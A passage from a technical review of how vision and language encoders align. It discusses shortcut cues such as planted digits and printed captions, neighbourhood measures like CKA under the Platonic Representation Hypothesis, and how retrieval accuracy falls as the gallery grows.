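*Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) uses the word "hashes" for codes that identify a picture without describing it, after the short strings that identify computer files. Altering the two copies of a picture independently makes their hashes differ, so the model has to learn to match them by something both copies still share. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) reports that more complex combinations of independent alterations made the messages considerably more informative about the objects in the pictures.

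In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) went further and had the networks communicate about sets of pictures. In one version, a teacher network received ten pictures that fit a concept, such as red triangles, and ten that did not. It sent a message of up to five symbols, which a student network used to sort a different collection of pictures into members and non-members. Mu and Goodman measured how closely messages matched concepts, from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). In the ordinary game with a single target, the student was 98% accurate on new concepts, but the match was 0.04. When the two networks received different sets of pictures, accuracy fell to 75% and the match rose to 0.66. When they received the same set, accuracy was 87% and the match was 0.59.

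When the teacher and student each saw a single picture, and the two pictures were different, the messages became more systematic for photographs of birds but not for the artificial shapes. This fits the mixed result of Bouchacourt and Baroni's beaver game. Larger sets of pictures made the messages more systematic for both birds and shapes.

### Digits planted in images and captions

Images and captions already differ more than two crops of one photograph do. A tag can help match them only if it leaves a trace in both the pixels and the words. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested such a tag in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They gave every image in Flickr30k and MS-COCO its own number, pasted the number across the top of the image in handwritten digits, and added it to the end of each caption. A caption about a baseball player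 at bat ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". The original content was still there, so an encoder that learned everything useful would still have learned that content.

They fine-tuned CLIP and trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch on these pairs, using the contrastive loss for both. Both models scored perfectly when the test images and captions also had digits. The table shows their Recall@1 for finding a caption from an image when they were tested on ordinary images and captions.

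| Model and dataset | Trained without digits | Trained with digits | With digits, plus caption reconstruction | With digits, plus feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

VSE++ learned only the digits. CLIP lost much of its earlier ability, and its scores fell below those of the version the researchers started from. This is probably because the contrastive loss is close to zero once the digits identify the right caption in every batch, so training does little to make the encoders represent the rest of the picture.

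When Bleeker and colleagues drew each pair's number tag from a limited range, scores on ordinary pairs fell as the range grew. When every pair had the same number, CLIP's scores did not change, since the number could not be used to tell pairs apart.

The last two columns show two attempts to fix the problem. Caption reconstruction adds a second loss, which requires the caption's embedding to contain enough information to recover a separate language model's representation of the sentence. A serial number doesn't contain that information, so the text encoder has to keep some of the caption's content. Feature modification alters the similarity scores during training to weaken the features the model currently relies on. Reconstruction helped both models. Feature modification helped only CLIP, but by more than reconstruction did. Neither method brought either model back to its score without digits.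 The two methods had separate baselines, but these differed by less than one percentage point.

The experiment shows that contrastive training will use a strong shortcut if the data contains one. It doesn't show how often real data contains one, because the researchers added the digits themselves.

### Captions printed inside images

The internet images used to train CLIP-style models contain a natural version of the planted digits, since some words appear both in a picture and in its caption. A photograph of a book cover, for example, often has the title as its caption. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a widely used collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. They found text in 54.6% of the images. A third of all the images contained at least one word of their own caption, and about 15% of all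 caption words were printed in the matching image, or 30% allowing for misread letters.

They then tested whether CLIP uses this text. They erased the text from images by filling it in from the surrounding pixels, and measured the similarity that OpenAI's CLIP gives to each image and its caption. Because erasing anything damages an image, they also erased areas of the same shapes in places that did not match the text, as a control. The average similarity was 0.336 for the original images with text, 0.326 after erasing the control areas, and 0.297 after erasing the text. Images that had never contained text averaged 0.322. Losing the text therefore accounted for most of the drop, and left these pairs matching less well than pairs whose images never had text.

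LAION's builders filtered their data with the same CLIP model, discarding pairs with a similarity below 0.28. CLIP gives higher scores to images with their captions printed on them, so the filter favoured such pairs in the data later used to train new models. In tests on images of words printed on a plain background, the model trained on LAION-2B matched the words to the images more strongly than OpenAI's original did.

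Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on three million pairs each, and tested them on naming ImageNet objects without further training. A model trained on a random sample was 20.4% accurate, and one trained only on images with text was 7.1% accurate. When every word of every caption was also printed in the image, accuracy was 1.2% (chance is 0.1%). When the images contained text but the captions did not repeat it, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the random sample. Text in the images reduced accuracy mainly when the captions repeated it, which let the encoders match pairs without recognising anything else.

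The effect on retrieval scores depended on the test. The researchers trained BLIP, another image-text model, on different selections of three million pairs. They then fine-tuned and tested it on MS-COCO, whose captions describe everyday scenes, and TextCaps, whose captions require reading the text in the picture. The table gives Recall@1.

| Images in pre-training | MS-COCO, caption to image | TextCaps, caption to image | MS-COCO, image to caption | TextCaps, image to caption |
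|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 48.9% | 56.3% | 65.5% | 72.5% |
| Only images without text | 50.0% | 31.8% | 66.5% | 48.7% |
| Only images with text | 42.9% | 70.1% | 58.5% | 81.4% |

The model that learned from text scored 38 points higher than the model that did not at finding TextCaps images, but 7 points lower at finding MS-COCO images. A reader could not tell from either difference alone which model represents pictures better.

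It is also debatable whether reading is a shortcut. The words on a poster are part of its meaning under the definition of semantic content used here. Reading would be a shortcut if the encoder copied without understanding, for example by matching "SALE" to the word "sale" but not to "discounts available". Lin and colleagues found that CLIP spots longer printed words better than shorter ones, which suggests that it does something close to copying. Matches made that way would not be good evidence that CLIP recognises what is for sale.

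### Traces of cameras and file formats

Other shared cues are invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 image encoders and found that their embeddings record how a photograph was made and stored. Using embeddings from the best CLIP-style models, a linear classifier could identify which of six JPEG compression levels an image had gone through, with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

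These traces affect retrieval. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and tested whether an encoder could find the second photograph from the first. Every encoder did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the query, and Recall@1 could fall from near-perfect to below 85%. The gallery still held the same kinds of objects, so the lower score reflected the camera. CLIP-style encoders showed the largest gap, which the researchers attribute to training without heavy image alteration. A CLIP-style model they trained with such alterations kept less camera information in its embeddings than one trained without them. The same remedy worked in the referential games.

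These tests matched photographs to photographs. Captions rarely record a compression level, so the trace could help match images to captions only indirectly, for example if a website's photographs all had the same compression and its captions all followed the same house style.

Video offers a direct link of this kind. A synchronisation model learns whether a soundtrack and a moving picture are in step, ideally from events such as a ball hitting a bat. *Sparse in Space and Time* (2022) reports that some video and audio formats leave marks in the signal that reveal how far into the recording a clip begins. If both streams carry such marks, a model can compare the two times without using the content of either stream. The paper tests for these marks by training a network to predict when a randomly chosen clip starts, which should be nearly impossible without them. The network did significantly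 better than chance on video frames stored in the MPEG-4 format.

Researchers can remove a cue once they know about it. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on artificial diagrams and captions in which only the arrows, not the text labels or the positions of the boxes, indicated the answer.

### Why a shortcut has to be shown

The reply is that captions written by people have little in common with photographs except what the photographs show. An annotator who describes a picture of a dog on a beach does not know the picture's file number or compression level. A model could in principle match pairs by an arbitrary tag, but anyone who claims that a particular model does this should have to identify the tag.

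Bleeker and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they put the digits in only the images, or only the captions, CLIP's scores on ordinary pairs did not fall. A cue helps with matching only if it appears in both the image and the caption, and most low-level properties of a photograph have no counterpart in a sentence. In this respect, ordinary image-caption training is more like Dessì and colleagues' game with altered copies, where the ability to communicate about noise disappeared, than like their game with identical ones. Saha and colleagues' result also supports the reply, since their vision and language models were trained separately and could not have developed a private code. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 107 million LAION pairs after discarding every image in which their software found text. It named ImageNet objects with 52.6% accuracy, against 63.3% for OpenAI's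 CLIP, which had almost four times as much data, so most of what CLIP can recognise does not seem to depend on reading text in images.

The reply works well against serial numbers but less well against cues that are part of the content, such as the colour of the sand in the four-item example or the colour that was enough for Lazaridou and colleagues' networks. Such cues occur in both photographs and captions because people mention them. An encoder that relied on them would retrieve well but miss much of a caption's content, possibly including its word order. In brain recordings, the equivalent worry is that a decoder matches pictures by low-level visual properties rather than by what they depict.

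To show that a model uses such a cue, researchers have to change only the cue and control for the damage the change does, as Lin and colleagues did when they erased text. This method finds only cues that someone has thought to test. The noise test doesn't require guessing a cue, because any success on random input shows that the networks are using a code that works without objects. But it applies only where both networks can receive the same random input, so it can't be used for matching images with captions, since a picture of noise has no correct caption.

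## The case for comparing neighbourhoods instead of retrieving matches

In the third view of alignment, two representations are aligned if they organise the same items in similar ways, even if they do not share a space and items cannot be matched to their partners. If photographs of dogs lie close together and far from photographs of buses, the dog captions should also lie close together and far from the bus captions in the text encoder's own space. By this standard, separately trained vision and language models can be aligned, and can even be more aligned than a pair of encoders with excellent retrieval scores.

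### Similarities within each space

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed measuring the similarity of every pair of items within each of two representations and then comparing the two sets of similarities. The method never compares a vector in one space with a vector in the other, so the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. Bouchacourt and Baroni's rank correlations for their game-playing networks are a measure of this kind.

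Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap compares lists of neighbours. Let $A_k(i)$ be the $k$ items whose photographs are most similar to photograph $i$, and $B_k(i)$ the $k$ items whose captions are most similar to caption $i$. The overlap is the average share of items that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_k(i)\cap B_k(i)|}{k}$$

It is 1 when the lists always agree, and it averages $k/(n-1)$ for unrelated embeddings.

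Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities at once. Let the matrix $K$ hold the similarities between photographs and $L$ those between captions. The tester centres each matrix by subtracting the mean of an entry's row and the mean of its column and adding back the overall mean, which gives $\bar K$ and $\bar L$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

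This is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each treated as one long vector. It is 1 when the centred similarities are proportional to each other.

Suppose the four items from the first worked example have these invented similarities within each space:

| Pair of items | Between photographs | Between captions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on beach, dog on grass | .8 | .7 |
| Dog on beach, red bus | .2 | .1 |
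| Dog on beach, bowl of soup | .1 | .1 |
| Dog on grass, red bus | .3 | .2 |
| Dog on grass, bowl of soup | .1 | .1 |
| Red bus, bowl of soup | .2 | .3 |

In both spaces, each dog's nearest neighbour is the other dog, and the soup's nearest neighbour is the bus. The bus's photograph is nearest to the dog on grass, but its caption is nearest to the soup. The overlap at k = 1 is therefore 3/4, compared with 1/3 by chance. CKA is 0.99.

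If the two dog photographs exchange captions, the overlap stays at 3/4 and CKA falls only to 0.98. In the earlier retrieval example, the same exchange would cut text-to-image accuracy from 4/4 to 2/4. If the dog on the beach exchanges captions with the bus, the overlap falls to 1/4 and CKA to 0.76. Overlap and CKA both fall much more when unlike items exchange captions than when similar items do.

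Rotating one of the spaces changes neither measure. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property, but they argued against measures that also stay the same when a space is stretched in some directions. Such measures can't distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are items.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim about this kind of alignment in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the world that produces them.

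Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because a larger model is more likely to find the best one. They add that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell whether the two occurred close together in time. Its best representation makes the similarity of two observations equal to

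$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c$$

where $c$ is a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the logarithm of how many times more often the two observations occur together than they would by chance. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same one. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their events do, and so do the two sentences. A learner trained only on images and a learner trained only on sentences therefore arrive at the same similarities.

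The argument strictly holds only if images and sentences each contain all the information about an event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real ones do not, and mention that it is hard to draw a picture that conveys a belief in freedom of speech. *Reality and Practice*, a philosophical response, accepts the evidence of convergence but rejects the Platonic framing. It points out that the argument ends at a statistic about which observations occur together in the data, which is less than a model of reality.

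Huh and colleagues measured neighbour overlap at k = 10 on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of a vision model. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

### What happens in a larger gallery

Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with far more candidates. For a standard pairing of DINOv2 with an OpenLLaMA language model, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs to 0.008 with a gallery of 15 million pairs. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

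Some decline is expected because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter selection than ten out of 1,024. Comparing models of the same modality gives stronger evidence. As the gallery grew to a million, the overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for a smaller and a larger OpenLLaMA model, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Overlap within a modality fell by at most half over a range in which overlap between modalities fell about fiftyfold.

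Koepke and colleagues explain the difference with a photograph of a car. In a small gallery, both models may have the same nearest neighbour because there is only one other car. In a large gallery, the vision model's nearest photograph shows a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption names the same model of car. Both are reasonable neighbours, but they are different items.

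When k was set to 1% of the gallery, the overlap stayed about level across gallery sizes. On a million pairs, the finding that better language models align better with vision models disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories, and that there is no evidence that they converge on fine detail.

Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write descriptions of about 500 words for the million images. The overlap was higher with these descriptions at every gallery size but still fell as the gallery grew, so sparse captions are not the main cause of the decline.

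They then used the class labels of ImageNet to find where vision and language models agree, taking the agreement between pairs of vision models as the ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the ceiling on CKA, but only 51–58% on a rank correlation of all the pairwise distances. The results differ because CKA gives most of its weight to the few directions in which embeddings vary most. For the pair of models they examined most closely, the top three directions carried 80% of the CKA weight. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Models of the same modality agreed on the remaining directions, so these were not just noise.

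*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a similar concentration. It trains an image model and a text model separately, each to predict the embedding of one view of an item from another view. After the best rotation to align their embeddings, the correlation was 0.70 in the text space's main direction and about 0.1 by the 60th direction. The paper notes that noise in the weaker directions would produce the same trend, so this result alone cannot show that the models disagree about details.

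### How to read the size of a score

Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to what the models represent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual estimate of CKA is above zero even for unrelated embeddings, by an amount that grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Larger models have wider embeddings, so they look more aligned. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which raises the score further. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on embedding width.

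Their correction shuffles the pairing many times, recomputes the score each time, including the search over layers, and finds the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

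Koepke and colleagues respond that the surviving agreement is not really local. Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1% of the gallery, a range where the overlap reflects broad categories. Calibration removes the part of a score due to chance, but the comparison is still coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests treating the various measures as a set of criteria and describing what two models share by which criteria they meet.

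*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides reference points for interpreting a calibrated overlap score, measured at k = 10 among 1,024 pairs. Separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on MS-COCO and on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, detailed captions. Two models of the same modality scored about 0.5, so 0.3 is a larger share of what is achievable than it first appears. CLIP and SigLIP 2 scored below the separately trained models, although they were trained contrastively to align images with text. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B had the highest score between images and text, and it also has some of the best published retrieval results. A model can therefore have both good retrieval and high overlap, but CLIP's result shows that training for retrieval doesn't guarantee high overlap.

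Herbst and colleagues also question how much the link between alignment and language ability has weakened. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models show less alignment than the old trend predicts from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. On the informative DOCCI captions, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between overlap and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, but only 0.46 on the noisier Wikipedia captions. Alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on arithmetic word problems. Herbst and colleagues used neighbourhoods of about 1% of the gallery, so their result is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion about fine detail.

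Noise in the captions can also change which model appears to be better aligned. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats a caption's embedding as the sum of a part that depends on the scene and a part that depends on what one annotator happened to write. If the deviations in the two modalities are unrelated, the measured value splits into three factors:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\text{image}}\times A_{\text{text}}$$

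Here $\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the alignment of the scene parts. Each $A$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how consistently a model represents different observations of one scene. Several captions per scene are enough to estimate $A$. On 5,000 video clips, a prediction from two captions per clip came within 0.004 of the alignment that Kutlu measured after averaging 6, 12 and 18 captions. On single captions, a 22-million-parameter sentence encoder was better aligned than every 7-billion-parameter language model. After the correction, it fell behind one family of language models on the video clips, so its lead on single captions came partly from its consistency. The corrected figure measures alignment with the average caption that annotators would write, so it cannot include anything they all leave out.

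Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA between a vision model and a language model strongly predicts how well their method can align the two without paired data, though the alignment is only coarse.

### Giving every image a similar image's caption

Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, tested whether these measures depend on pairing each image with the right caption. They kept every embedding fixed and changed only the pairing. A separate text encoder, MPNet, rated how similar the captions were. An optimiser then gave every image another image's caption, using each caption once and maximising the total similarity between the original and replacement captions.

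They first did this with 5,000 MS-COCO images, DINOv2 and the language model All-RoBERTa, averaging the embeddings of each image's captions (usually five). For comparison, they shuffled some or all of the captions at random.

| Pairing | Images that keep their own captions | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0.72 |
| Random exchange | 80% | 0.46 |
| Random exchange | 60% | 0.26 |
| Random exchange | 0% | 0.01 |
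| Captions of a similar image | 0% | 0.66 |

CKA was higher with every image re-paired than with four images in five still correctly paired.

This would not count against CKA if the new captions fitted their images as well as the originals did, and some MS-COCO captions do fit several images. Two people therefore judged 400 of the new pairs, mixed with 100 control pairs, without knowing which were which. After weighting to represent the full set, both annotators rejected 61% of the new captions. They both rejected only 3 of 50 original pairs. Among the new pairs that both rejected, CKA kept 90% of its lead over a random re-pairing. In case MPNet and All-RoBERTa were too alike to give a fair test, Weng and colleagues also built a re-pairing from MS-COCO's object labels. Its CKA was 0.55, above the 0.46 for the random exchange that kept 80% of the pairs.

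They then applied the re-pairing to 22 models that do support retrieval, including CLIP and SigLIP, with one caption per image. The table gives medians over the models for the judged pairs, with recall averaged over both directions.

| Measure | Both judged wrong: before | After | Other pairs: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 56.0% | 2.5% | 39.4% | 9.2% |
| Recall@10 | 86.0% | 29.6% | 79.4% | 56.0% |
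| Neighbour overlap, k = 50 | .256 | .197 | .315 | .260 |

For captions that both annotators rejected, top-one retrieval fell almost to zero, but the neighbour overlap kept about three quarters of its value. The overlap expected by chance is .01.

Part of the fall in Recall@1 follows from the design. The rankings do not change, so if an image's own caption ranked first, the new one can't. Recall@1 was 56.0% with the original captions, so it could be at most about 44% with the new ones. The rest of the fall is informative. Among the images whose own caption had not ranked first, Weng and colleagues found that one SigLIP model ranked the new caption first for only 7.75%. The models separated the new captions from the originals, and for these images they usually ranked something else above both.

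Overlap survives because nine in ten of the new captions came from an image that shared at least one object category with the image that received them. A skiing photograph with a caption from another skiing photograph still has skiing captions around it. Weng and colleagues varied how similar the substitutes were, and found that CKA lost half of its lead over a random re-pairing only when the average similarity fell to 0.39. Neighbour overlap lost half of its lead at 0.53. Recall@1 had already lost more than half with the closest substitutes available, at about 0.69. Random captions average about 0.10.

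When Weng and colleagues selected the candidate model with the highest neighbour overlap or the highest CKA, its held-out Recall@1 was lower than that of the model selected by validation recall in every comparison, by between 1.3 and 20.4 percentage points. The share of neighbour overlap that a model lost under re-pairing was a better guide. It rose with Recall@1 on both MS-COCO and Flickr30k, while the overlap itself was negatively related to Recall@1 on one dataset and positively on the other.

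### Why near neighbours hardly affect CKA

CKA is a sum over pairs of items, which shows where its value comes from. With $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ rescaled so that the squares of each matrix's entries add up to one, Weng and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}c_{ij},\qquad c_{ij}=\sum_{m}(\bar K_{mi}-\bar K_{mj})(\bar L_{mi}-\bar L_{mj})$$

The first bracket is the difference between photographs $i$ and $j$ in their similarity to item $m$, and the second is the same difference for their captions. If $i$ and $j$ are a dog and a bus, their similarities to most other items differ in both spaces, and the products are large. If they are two dogs, their similarities to everything else are nearly the same, so both brackets are close to zero and their product is even smaller.

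In the four-item example, the two dogs form one of the six pairs but contribute only 1.5% of CKA, while the pair made up of the dog on the beach and the bus contributes 20%. In Weng and colleagues' data, pairs of items with closely neighbouring captions made up 1.7% of all pairs and contributed 0.26% of CKA. A model could therefore confuse every item with its closest neighbours while barely lowering its CKA score.

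The same algebra gives the exact effect of exchanging two captions:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CKA}=d^{\,\text{image}}_{ij}\,d^{\,\text{text}}_{ij}-2c_{ij}$$

Here each $d$ is the squared distance between the two items in that space, measured with the centred and rescaled similarities. The exchange raises CKA whenever $c_{ij}$ is less than half the product of the distances. This can happen with close neighbours, because the two spaces may place them slightly differently. In each of three test problems, between 126 and 135 of the 124,750 possible exchanges raised CKA above its value for the true pairing. About nine in ten of these involved near neighbours, though 4.4% of all possible exchanges do. An earlier method matches images to captions by searching for the pairing with the highest CKA, so on these problems even a perfect search would return a wrong pairing.

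The insensitivity comes from including so many distant pairs. When Weng and colleagues restricted CKA to each item's single nearest neighbour, the share of its lead that survived re-pairing fell from 0.92 to 0.40. Using fewer neighbours and a denser gallery, as Koepke and colleagues did, allows this kind of measure to test for fine detail.

### Shared organisation and shared meaning

When Weng and colleagues rotated the text embeddings of a SigLIP model and left its image embeddings alone, Recall@1 dropped from 47% to nearly zero, while CKA and neighbour overlap did not change. A low retrieval score is therefore not evidence that two spaces are organised differently, and a neighbourhood measure cannot show that a photograph's embedding will retrieve its caption.

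High scores on both retrieval and neighbourhood comparison would still not establish that the embeddings carry meaning. The networks in Bouchacourt and Baroni's guessing game organised pictures almost identically, but in a way that had little to do with what the pictures showed. The digits that Bleeker and colleagues planted in images and captions could have the same effect, because two encoders that placed items with similar numbers close together would give every item the same neighbours and also retrieve perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more general version of this point against the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that convergence may be only a spurious correlation unless something independent determines what a representation is about.

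The sharp fall in retrieval under re-pairing shows that a retrieval score depends on individual pairs. It does not show that the models understood the new captions to be wrong, because encoders that matched pairs by serial number would fall from 100% to zero, a steeper drop than any of the 22 models had.

Low scores are also ambiguous. The vision model that groups cars by pose and the language model that groups them by make both respond to something in the item's content, yet their neighbourhood overlap is zero. The definition of semantic content requires an embedding to stay stable under paraphrase and to change with the meaning. Kutlu's consistency factor comes closest to testing the first requirement, though different annotators' captions of one scene are not strict paraphrases. Testing the second requires candidates that differ from the right answer in a known way, and neither CKA over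 a whole collection nor retrieval among random captions supplies them.

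## How the number of distractors changes the score

A retrieval score usually falls as the gallery grows, even if the tester adds only random candidates. How fast it falls depends on how often each query's match ranks below a single random distractor. Two systems with the same score on a small gallery can therefore have very different scores on a large one.

### The formula

Take one query and its true match. The query's win rate, U, is the probability that the match outscores a random distractor. To rank first among N candidates, the match must beat all N − 1 distractors. If the tester draws them independently, this happens with probability U multiplied by itself N − 1 times. Averaging over queries gives the expected N-way accuracy:

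$$A_N=\mathbb{E}\left[U^{\,N-1}\right]$$

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016), in *How many faces can be recognized?*, proved this for any classifier that scores each candidate without reference to the others and never produces ties. Encoders with fixed embeddings meet the first condition, because the cosine similarity of a photograph and a caption doesn't depend on the other items in the gallery.

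N-way accuracy is calculated by raising each match's probability of beating one random distractor to the power N − 1, then averaging over queries. The power comes first because wins against different distractors are independent only for a given query. When queries are pooled, a match that has beaten one distractor is more likely to be an easy one, and so more likely to beat the next.

If the encoders rank candidates at random, U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average of $U^{N-1}$ is 1/N, which is chance accuracy.

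With two candidates, accuracy is the average of the win rate U, which is the pairwise accuracy. With three, it is the average of U², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of U. Each further candidate raises the power by one, so the curve depends on the whole distribution of win rates. If only the pairwise accuracy p is known, N-way accuracy can be anywhere from $p^{N-1}$, when every query has the same win rate, to p, when every query either always wins or always loses. For a pairwise accuracy of 95% and a gallery of 100, the range is 0.6% to 95%. Zheng and colleagues also proved that any distribution of win rates can arise from some population and scoring rule, so this range cannot be narrowed in general.

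### Two systems with the same pairwise accuracy

Suppose system A has U = 0.95 for every query. System B has U = 1 for 90% of its queries and U = 0.5 for the other 10%, so it always gets most queries right and guesses on the rest. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 95%. With 10 candidates, A scores 0.95⁹, or 63%, and B scores 90%. With 100 candidates, A scores 0.6% and B still scores 90%.

At N = 100, A scores below the 1% expected from random guessing. Each of its matches outscores exactly 95% of the population, so about five of the 99 distractors usually rank ahead of it. A is an extreme case, and no scoring rule that made full use of its information would behave this way. Zheng and colleagues proved that if candidates are scored by their true likelihood, high win rates are always more common than low ones.

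A might still be better than B for a search engine that shows 20 results. With 100 candidates, A would almost always rank the match in its top 20, while B would do so for about 90% of queries.

### Pairwise accuracy and top-one accuracy

Researchers often report pairwise, or two-way, accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An ROC curve plots the share of right answers a system accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as the acceptance threshold varies. In *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020) drew such a curve for each query by comparing the score of its match with the scores of the wrong candidates. They showed that the area under the average of these curves equals the expected two-way accuracy.

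Pairwise accuracy hides failures on the nearest distractors because it weights every distractor equally. A system that ranked every match 51st among 1,001 candidates would have a pairwise accuracy of 95% and a top-one accuracy of zero. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) points out that moving the right item from position 1,000 to 991 improves AUC by as much as moving it from position 10 to 1.

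Unlike pairwise accuracy, top-one accuracy in a large gallery is sensitive mainly to changes in win rates that are already close to 1. With 1,000 candidates, raising a query's win rate from 0.90 to 0.95 leaves its chance of success near zero. Raising it from 0.9999 to 0.99999 increases that chance from 90% to 99%, but barely changes pairwise accuracy.

Accuracy on a small random gallery is close to pairwise accuracy for the same reason. This has caused trouble in evaluating recommender systems, which researchers often test by ranking the item a user chose against a small sample of the catalogue. Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle showed that scores on such samples approach AUC as the sample shrinks, even for measures that emphasise the top ranks. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, study ways to correct the scores, and note that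 corrected estimates can still be quite inaccurate when only the first few positions count. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) reports that sampling changed how algorithms ranked against each other, and that larger samples gave rankings closer to those from the full catalogue.

### The equal-variance Gaussian model

A standard model fills the gap between A and B. Suppose that distractor scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that match scores follow one with the same standard deviation and mean d′. If a match scores z, its win rate is Φ(z), the share of the standard normal distribution below z. With φ for the standard normal density, averaging over match scores gives

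$$A_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(z-d')\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

For two candidates, this simplifies to Φ(d′/√2), because the difference between the two scores is also normal, with mean d′ and variance 2. A pairwise accuracy of 95% corresponds to d′ ≈ 2.33. The table compares that case with systems A and B.

| Gallery size | Chance | System A | System B | Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
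| 10 | 10% | 63% | 90% | 77% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 90% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 90% | 19% |

The Gaussian model has one unknown, d′, so the accuracy at one gallery size determines d′ and therefore the accuracy at every other size. Zheng and Benjamini derive from the same model an estimate of mutual information that has no ceiling, in which d′ is the square root of twice the information in nats.

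Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini tested the model on optical character recognition in the Telugu script, predicting accuracy on 400 characters from accuracy on 20. The model predicted 54.6% for a support vector machine that scored 54.5%, and 68.6% for a logistic regression that scored 71.1%. But it predicted 76.9% for a naive Bayes classifier that scored 60.1%, and 83.9% for a nearest-neighbour classifier that scored 59.1%. The model works when the scores are distributed roughly as it assumes, and you can't tell from a single accuracy whether they are.

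### Scores at different gallery sizes

In *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how the accuracy of one system, BLUR, changes with gallery size. BLUR matches EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) to the photographs that people were looking at. They kept the networks and the 200 test photographs fixed and added as many as 1,800 photographs of other kinds of things to the gallery.

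| Gallery size | Accuracy | Chance | Accuracy as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20.05% | 0.50% | 40 |
| 500 | 12.86% | 0.20% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 8.72% | 0.10% | 87 |
| 2,000 | 5.80% | 0.05% | 116 |

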